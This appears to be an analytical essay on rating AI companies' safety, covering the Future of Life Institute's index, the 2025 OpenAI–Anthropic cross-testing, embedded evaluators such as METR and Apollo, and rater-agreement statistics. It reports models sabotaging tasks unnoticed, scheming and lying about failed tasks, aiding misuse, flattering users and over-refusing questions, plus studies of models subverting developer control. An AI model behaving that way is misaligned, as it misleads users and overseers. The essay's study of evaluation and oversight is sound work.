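If *n* reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score moves by 1/(6*n*). That is about 0.024 with all seven reviewers and about 0.056 with three, both larger than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. One such change could also have dropped Google DeepMind below a C. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since December depends on 0.03 points, slightly more than the effect of one such change with seven reviewers.

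The letter grades also depend on rounding. The institute appears to always round down, so a company needs at least 2.7 for a B−. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have received a B−, OpenAI a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek a D−. Two of the institute's headline findings would then no longer have held: that no company scored above a C+, and that one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed.

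The order of the top four is much firmer. Google DeepMind is 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 0.69 ahead of Meta. On a panel of seven, two reviewers would have had to raise Google DeepMind's grade by a full letter in all six domains to move it past OpenAI. Removing any single domain would not change the order of these four, but it could matter more for lower-ranked companies. Without the domain on current harms, where xAI received an F, xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

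Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud even though Alibaba Cloud's published letter grades are the same in five domains and better in governance. The explanation must be in decimals that the letter grades don't show.

Comparing editions is harder still, because the panel changes. Two of the eight reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition have since left, and Trager has joined. If the two who left had graded every company one letter higher than the others did, their departure alone would have lowered every score by about 0.25. That can't fully explain the recent changes, since Anthropic's score hardly moved and Meta's rose. But a drop of 0.25 is as large as Z.ai's, so a change of that size needn't mean that the company changed.

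Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, even though one reviewer for that edition wrote that the company's retreat from its promise to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel may have thought that more detailed definitions and new outside reviews outweighed the retreat, or different reviewers may have graded the domain. Readers can't tell which explanation is right.

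### Confidential grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes comments from the panel but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers agree. A company gets the same C whether every reviewer chose a C or half chose an A and half an F. Outsiders also can't check whether one reviewer is consistently harsh, or whether reviewers who campaign on AI risk give different grades from those who don't.

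Confidentiality also makes it hard to compare domains. The institute concludes that existential safety is the industry's weakest domain, but its grades may be low partly because the harshest reviewers happened to grade it. Comparisons between companies within a domain are more reliable, because a reviewer who is equally harsh to all of them doesn't change their order.

Confidential grades may make reviewers more candid. A professor who fails a company may later want access to its models, a research grant from it, or a job there for one of her students. Some panel members don't need this protection. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for instance, publicly called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute could publish the number of reviewers and the spread of their grades for each domain, without names, and still keep most of the benefit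 of confidentiality. Readers who know the reviewers' opinions might still guess a few of the grades.

### What the panel doesn't know

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are true. It also struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. For example, the panel can't assess how much a company invests in protecting its model weights from theft, because companies rarely publish this.

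In the information-sharing domain, a company that publishes nothing deserves its low grade. In other domains, silence is only missing evidence, and reviewers must decide how to interpret it. Reviewers disagreed about governance at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. If one reviewer treats missing evidence as an F and another treats it as a C, the average is a D, a grade neither gave. All three companies received an F for governance, but this is weaker evidence of bad governance than an F based on documented failures would be.

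A company can also expose itself to criticism by answering honestly. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to the internal use of its models, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate risks before broad internal use. Companies that didn't disclose this information may do the same or worse. OpenAI still came first in risk assessment, so the disclosure can't have hurt its grade much. But the survey allows companies to skip questions, and a company that cared only about its grade would have a reason to skip one like this.

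Evidence from outside the companies corrects some of these errors. For instance, Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had published a critical memoir. The domain on current harms relies most on outside evidence, including public safety tests run by Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, and the companies rank differently there than they do overall. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both received a C− in this domain and Meta a D−, although Meta is ahead of both overall. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a jury finding of $375 million. Outside evidence is also biased, because journalists and courts have more to find at a company with more users.

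A panel that looks for published policies may also underrate Chinese companies, which often follow binding rules and government standards where American companies publish voluntary policies. The institute therefore gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. Reviewers still have to decide whether a company deserves credit for obeying the law. In December 2025 they commended safety practices that Chinese law required. In 2026 the institute said the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership".

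### The institute's stake in the grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. It called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research in 2023, according to The Decoder. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the institute, links to its announcement of a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The institute openly intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and bad grades also support its political case. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that when the December 2025 edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the results on a lack of regulation and called for an "FDA for AI".

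Two of the ten indicators on information sharing concern the Future of Life Institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms that the institute organised the statement. A company can therefore improve its safety grade by cooperating with the institute or supporting its campaign.

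The effect is probably small. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up a fifth of the domain and a thirtieth of the overall score, so the difference between an F and an A on both would move the overall score by only 0.13. That couldn't change the order of the top four, and no leader of those companies signed the statement anyway. It could easily have decided fifth place, because Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Answering the survey is at least some evidence of openness, but a company could oppose a ban on superintelligence and still take great care over safety.

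The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest. They may have no financial conflicts, but some have conflicts arising from the causes they support. Russell signed the superintelligence statement, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Such reviewers may well grade every company harshly, which would lower the grades without changing the ranking. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the grades, but the panel's views could still affect it, because one indicator rewards leaders for publicly acknowledging catastrophic risks. A panel that considered those risks remote might give a better grade to Mistral, whose leaders play them down.

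The institute has stronger safeguards against financial conflicts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, it takes no money from governments, big technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Its largest donor, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, has no role in its decisions, and its directors follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Fortune (2020) reported that one director, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in DeepMind. Musk funded the institute's first grant programme, but his company xAI now has an F, so the panel shows no sign of favouring an early donor.

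Outside reviewers assign the grades, which limits the institute's influence, but its staff still choose the indicators, gather the evidence and recruit the panel. The institute publishes the evidence and the survey answers, so companies and critics can check them for mistakes, and it provides an address for corrections. These measures are better at exposing false statements about a company than a biased choice of indicators.

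Tegmark defends the index partly by its effect on companies. He told Axios that the survey was already influencing their internal discussions, and that more than half of them now take part, compared with little or no interest at first. But participation hasn't grown since December, when five of eight companies answered the survey. In 2026 five of nine did, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out. Even if participation rose, it would show that companies care about their grades but wouldn't show that the grades are accurate.

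Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It argues that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. The objection is partly valid for the indicator on whether a company prevents customers from training away its safeguards, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model. But releasing weights doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework or answering a survey, and Mistral did neither.

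### Other ways of grading companies

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks as one part of its own ratings, using SaferAI's indicators. These cover how well a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for them. The institute also uses SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel decides the scores. A mistake in that evidence can therefore bias both ratings.

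SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second among the five companies they both rated in July 2025. But SaferAI ranked Meta third, ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI, while the Institute ranked it behind them. The two rankings don't necessarily contradict each other, because a company can write a good framework and do badly in the other five domains.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a method for grading companies' safety frameworks but does not rank companies. Graders give a framework an A to F on each of seven criteria, using 21 indicators as a guide. The criteria cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. Graders can use the rubric in a survey of experts, a Delphi study (in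 which experts revise their grades after seeing one another's reasons) or an audit. An auditor with access to the company could judge compliance far better than a panel that reads published documents.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids much of the problem of missing evidence by grading only disclosure. Its researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer reveals the sources of its training data. If a company says nothing about an item, the correct answer is "no". A company can be very open about a dangerous model, so a high score isn't a safety rating, and there is no reason to expect the index's ranking to match one based on safety.

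Companies can contest their provisional scores in the Stanford index before publication. This is a good way to correct factual errors, but like Anthropic's follow-up interviews, it tends to correct only the errors that lowered a company's score, since a company has no reason to report points it received by mistake. To catch errors in the company's favor, the researchers would have to recheck a sample of the points they granted as carefully as the ones the company disputes.

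## What happens when rival developers and outside evaluators check a system?

A rival developer can test a system itself, which a panel that grades companies from documents doesn't do. The developer also already employs people who know how such models fail. The clearest case of peer rating between AI developers took place in June and early July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Both published the results on 27 August.

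### How the companies tested each other

Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

The testers used the public APIs, and each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models that would have interrupted the tests. The results are therefore about the models themselves, and a customer using ChatGPT might see different behaviour. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that, to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, the companies exchanged results before publishing them.

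Anthropic automated much of its testing. A variant of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user, starting from 250 prompts that covered different kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4 then judged the conversations, normally without seeing which model it was scoring, though a few models revealed this by stating their names. The main scores average the results from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

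Hiding the names prevents a judge from favouring Claude because it is Claude, but the judge can still favour answers that resemble its own. Anthropic's researchers also knew which company's models they were testing when they picked the examples to publish.

### What they found

| Behaviour | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most permissive, o3 and Sonnet 4 the most cautious |
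| Flattering users | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Sabotaging a task unnoticed | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they were more capable in this test setup |
| Putting the operator's instructions above the user's | OpenAI | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) | OpenAI | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini, partly because of grading errors |
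| Answering factual questions without inventing facts | OpenAI | Claude models made few errors but refused up to 70% of questions |
| Scheming, such as lying about a failed task | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

Anthropic found no egregiously misaligned model from either company. Its overall verdict on o3 and o4-mini was favourable, but the evidence was stronger for o3. In the same report, Bowman and colleagues grouped o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. Even o3 did no better than the Claude models when Anthropic used a second automated tester, which chose its own lines of attack.

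GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs and bombs and planning terrorist attacks. Their instructions encouraged cooperation, but beyond that a plain request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it often gave less complete help and required more elaborate excuses from users.

In both reports, o3 was among the safest models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse than o3. Sonnet 4 also did well in both, on misuse in Anthropic's tests and on scheming in OpenAI's. The agreement is some evidence that these findings are right, because each company used its own tests. But both companies relied on artificial scenarios and automated graders, so their results could share some errors.

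Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings on refusals seem to conflict because the companies measured different things. Anthropic looked at refusals to do harmless work in high-stakes scenarios, such as routine tasks in computer security. It reported that o3 wrongly refused requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) asked for obscure facts without letting the models search the web, and found that the Claude models refused far more often than its own.

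On one of OpenAI's two sets of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers and differed mainly in how often they answered. In a hypothetical example, one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, both models score zero. If a wrong answer loses two points, the cautious model does better, with −15 against −50. If it loses half a point, the model that answers everything does better, with 25 against 7.5. A safety rating based on these tests therefore depends on a judgement about how bad wrong answers are, which the tests can't measure.

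### Why the scores don't rank the companies

Both companies warned against exact comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. In most of Anthropic's tests, models had to write commands for their tools as ordinary text, a format Anthropic had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic's setup also discarded the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini between turns.

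Such handicaps can also make the rival look safer than it is. A model that uses its tools badly may attempt sabotage but fail to carry it out. Anthropic thought this sort of difference explained most of the Claude models' greater success at sabotage.

Some of the tests were probably harder for the models of the company that wrote them. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations in which people had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Claude has different weaknesses, so it could pass tests that o3 fails, and OpenAI said it expected Claude to do well for this reason. OpenAI had also developed nearly all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems, and had to change them before it could run them on o3 and o4-mini.

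Each company in the exchange gave its rival some better marks than itself, but a company whose tests target its own models' weaknesses will tend to do that even if the rival's models are no safer.

OpenAI's jailbreak test shows how a grader can introduce an unintended bias. The test put each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises, and an automated grader scored the answers. In one case, a landlord who despised babies, old people and people with disabilities asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused to help with discrimination, but failed Opus 4, which ignored the prejudice and listed lawful criteria that apply to every applicant.

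The automated grader made errors on every model's answers, but it made them more often on the Claude models' answers. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models on this test. If OpenAI had published the automated scores unchecked, it would have given its competitor an unfairly low rating even while acting honestly.

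### Were the rivals honest?

Both companies showed some restraint toward their competitor. OpenAI corrected its grader's errors when it could have left them alone, and the corrections helped Anthropic. Anthropic published the finding that its own model, Opus 4, was among the most prone to encouraging users' delusions. Friendship can't explain this restraint. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

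But the conditions made it easy for the companies to be fair. Each knew that the other was writing a report about it and would see its results before publication. Outsiders could test the same public models, which made exaggeration risky. The models were already on sale, so a bad rating couldn't delay a launch. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, and each company wrote that its new model had improved on some of the problems its rival had found.

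A developer that rates a rival's unreleased model in private, without being rated in return, would have more to gain and less to fear from being harsh. The 2025 exchange is little evidence of how such a developer would behave. Readers also can't tell from one public round whether the two companies were honest or went easy on each other, because the reports might have looked similar either way. A neutral group could test for this by running both companies' tests on all six models and comparing its conclusions with theirs.

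Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and testers must learn to use unfamiliar models. They thought developers could more practically publish their tests for anyone to run. Publishing the tests would also remove the rival's control over which results the public sees.

### The terms of METR's reviews

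An outside evaluator can see material a developer would never show a competitor, but it has to accept the developer's conditions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a well-documented example. The first covered Anthropic's 2025 argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR received drafts with and without the passages Anthropic planned to remove from the public version, and obtained more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the risk report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

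METR (2026) then reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted copy. This time Anthropic also gave METR a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR therefore knew much more than a panel working from public documents, but it was reviewing a case that Anthropic had written. Such a reviewer can find a weak step in the argument but is less likely to notice a danger missing from it.

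The terms are clearest for METR's next review, which criticised Anthropic's staff survey. Anthropic shared its unpublished material on 6 March 2026 with a small team at METR, which could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April. Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if Anthropic did. Anthropic could also veto publication. It did not remove anything or use the veto.

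A veto matters even if the developer rarely uses it. Suppose an evaluator writes five critical and five favourable reviews, and the developer blocks three of the critical ones. Readers then see seven reviews, and 29% of them are critical instead of 50%. An evaluator may also soften a review so that the developer won't block it.

Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. In the example, readers who knew about all ten reviews would at least notice that three were missing. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish serious criticism, which is reassuring, but this was a mild test because METR agreed that the risk was very low. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have allowed METR to publish the opposite conclusion. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

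Sharing a draft with the developer lets it correct factual errors in the draft and fix its own report in response. But the developer can also talk the evaluator out of a valid objection before anyone else hears about it. METR reduced this problem by publishing its original review alongside the updated one and advising readers to use the original. Otherwise, Anthropic's corrections could have made it look as if the company had got these points right from the start.

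METR has since obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. The participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Who pays?

Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is also discussing pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves, and that it acknowledges there is no settled standard for funding. Self-funding removes one reason to please the developer, but it limits the work to what donors will support. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, doubts that evaluators have a workable business model. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," he said in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the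 spotlight*.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet that standard and still have a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. As a large consultancy, it may not need Anthropic's fees, but it has their joint business to protect, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has proposed a stricter rule in an open letter, under which an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. The rule is sensible, although it would also exclude some of the group's competitors.

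An evaluator can have a financial stake in its relationship with a developer that its fees and contracts don't reveal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire cares about more than money. But an evaluator has such a stake if it could one day sell itself to the developer. OpenAI says its rules for embedded evaluators include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

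### What limited access leaves out

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on company procedures that an evaluator can't rate from the finished model alone, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning.

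Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill the gap, but their agreements differ widely.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and attempts to break safeguards | Early stage, with less access than METR |
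| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control | OpenAI can withhold some information and selects the staff Apollo meets |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
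| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so Anthropic seems to have conceded some control during the negotiations.

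Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish, so if one publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or couldn't publish what it found. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can dispute. METR has the highest level of access.

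Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. It covers four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement limits access to these claims and to particular models and periods. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

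Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. Apollo can therefore use an employee's private worry to decide where to look, but the public may never learn of it. Apollo's best protection is being able to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal weakens Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that some information is missing, but not what it is.

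Apollo Research prefers to rate specific claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them in public. Such a rating is much more precise than a general verdict that a company is safe, but the method works less well if the developer can keep awkward claims off the list.

The other agreements with OpenAI are narrower still. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents, but OpenAI agreed only to a study of one training run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under negotiation. Leaving out internal incidents matters. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI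 and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations in a lawsuit, but an evaluator with access to the incident records could help establish whether they are true.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The three also argue that the terms of the new assessments make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They know the company well but have a grievance against it, and outsiders can't yet tell which account of the dismissals is right. Either way, employees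 who have seen colleagues dismissed may be less candid with an evaluator, especially if OpenAI chooses who attends the interview.

### Pledges and laws

The companies' promises differ in strength. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". They did not promise that evaluator the same level of access.

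OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge because they are brief and give evaluators much less access than an employee has. He adds that none of them involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the programme as a first step and thinks the evaluators are well chosen.

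The AI Safety Index puts some public pressure on companies to use outside evaluators, because doing so counts towards their grades. Six questions in the Future of Life Institute's company survey are about outside testing. The institute could also survey the evaluators, asking who paid them, what other business they have with the company and what they were unable to see, and then compare the answers.

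Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the two new state laws that will require developers to undergo regular audits. California's law may help a developer or customer find a competent verifier. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, embedded evaluators will depend mainly on agreements that a developer can decline to renew.

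## How far do raters agree with one another?

In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave one set of ratings to the other's models. A different tester might have given different ratings. When OpenAI's staff reread answers that its automated grader had marked, they disagreed with some of the marks. If a rating depends heavily on who gives it, it reflects the rater more than the system.

### Measuring agreement

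The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two raters label the same way. Suppose two people label the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They agree that 90 are safe and two are unsafe. Of the other eight, each person flags four that the other passed. They therefore agree on 92% of the answers. But each calls 94% of the answers safe, so two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%.

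Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the raters' agreement was 0.92 and chance agreement was 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If half the answers had been unsafe and the raters had still disagreed on eight, four in each direction, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84.

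Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement when nearly all cases fall into one category. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. For the first 100 answers, raw agreement is 92%, kappa is 0.29 and AC1 is 0.91. Kappa is usually more useful for safety, because dangerous answers are rare and the point of rating is to find them. The two raters flagged ten answers between them, but both flagged only two of those.

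In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments from human and AI reviews of scientific papers were correct. The pairs agreed on 85.8% of the comments. Their kappa was 0.28, which is usually labelled "fair" agreement, but their AC1 was 0.82, which is usually labelled "almost perfect".

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated:

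ICC = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of severity + variance of noise)

In the invented example near the start, the standard deviation was 8 points for severity and 4 for noise, so their combined variance is 64 + 16 = 80. If the systems' true safety has a standard deviation of 10, the ICC is 100/180, or 0.56. If the systems are more alike, with a standard deviation of 4, the ICC is 16/96, or 0.17. The raters are equally good in both cases. A low ICC can therefore mean either that the raters are poor or that the systems they rated are similarly safe.

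Averaging several raters helps. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.34 and seven raters, the formula gives 2.38/3.04, or about 0.78. It assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which isn't true when they rely on the same flawed evidence. Outsiders can't apply it to the AI Safety Index's seven reviewers because their individual grades are confidential.

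### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

The most detailed recent study of expert agreement on AI safety is about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, they worked alone, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

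Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor, which by a common rule of thumb means an intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.40. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for how well the answer made an AI's limits clear, to 0.295, for active listening. It was 0.16 for the likelihood of harm and 0.19 for its severity. With all factors pooled, it was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of the three, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

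The three psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where each score was on average about 0.6 points from the mean of the three. They disagreed least about answers on attention deficit disorder, where the average distance was 0.46 points. So they disagreed somewhat more on some of the answers where a mistake could be fatal.

One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%) on the factor about the limits of an AI. Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored as 4. In an interview afterwards, C explained that an answer could get a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

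If A gives an answer a 4 because it is good by A's standard, and C gives it a 2 because it lacks something C considers essential, the average is 3, a score neither thinks it deserves. Jafari and colleagues argue that such an average is a compromise between clinical philosophies, one that nobody chose and perhaps nobody holds. More raters wouldn't solve this. At a single-rater reliability of 0.087, it would take 42 psychiatrists for the average to reach a reliability of 0.8, and that average, though very stable, would mostly reflect how many of them thought like A and how many like C.

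Jafari and colleagues conclude from the interviews that the disagreement is principled and that further training wouldn't remove it. This is convincing for Rater C's scores, because one simple rule explains nearly all of them, but it is less clear for the other factors. The study had only three raters, and each rated every answer once, so it can't show how often a psychiatrist would disagree with their own earlier rating. People can also come up with principles after the fact to explain inconsistent decisions.

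Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two raters and graded scales, was −0.20 for the factor on which C scored so low. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, others scored low. But a constant difference in severity can also produce a negative alpha. If one rater always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, alpha is about −1, even though neither is reacting to the answers. The paper is inconsistent about which end of the two harm scales is bad, so it is unclear whether C, who gave the highest scores on both, found the answers unusually dangerous or unusually safe.

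Even so, the psychiatrists had the same evidence, similar training and no obvious stake in any of the four models. A panel that grades whole companies has to answer a broader question with patchier evidence. But companies may differ more than these answers did, which would raise the ICC even if the panel's members were no better at rating.

### Annotators and red-teamers

Developers train and test their models with the help of annotators, people who label large numbers of prompts or answers. Red-teamers are people who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had 26 professional red-teamers write 726 prompts and gave them to eight models. Annotators then rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them, and nobody rated answers to their own prompts. Five of the eight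 models show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Model | Identical scores | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

AC2 is the version of AC1 for graded scales. By that measure, annotators agreed most about the two Claude models and least about Mistral's Pixtral 12B. By alpha, they agreed much more about Pixtral than about the Claude models. This is partly because Pixtral's answers ranged from harmless to very harmful, while annotators rarely found anything harmful in Claude Sonnet 3.5's, which left little variation for them to agree about. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also rarely gave harmful answers and has the highest alpha. Ford and colleagues think that the Claude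 models and GPT-5 gave more ambiguous answers. They also report that most disagreements were by a single point, usually over whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful. The three researchers work at Appen, a company that provides data annotation, so they have an interest in showing that human ratings are dependable.

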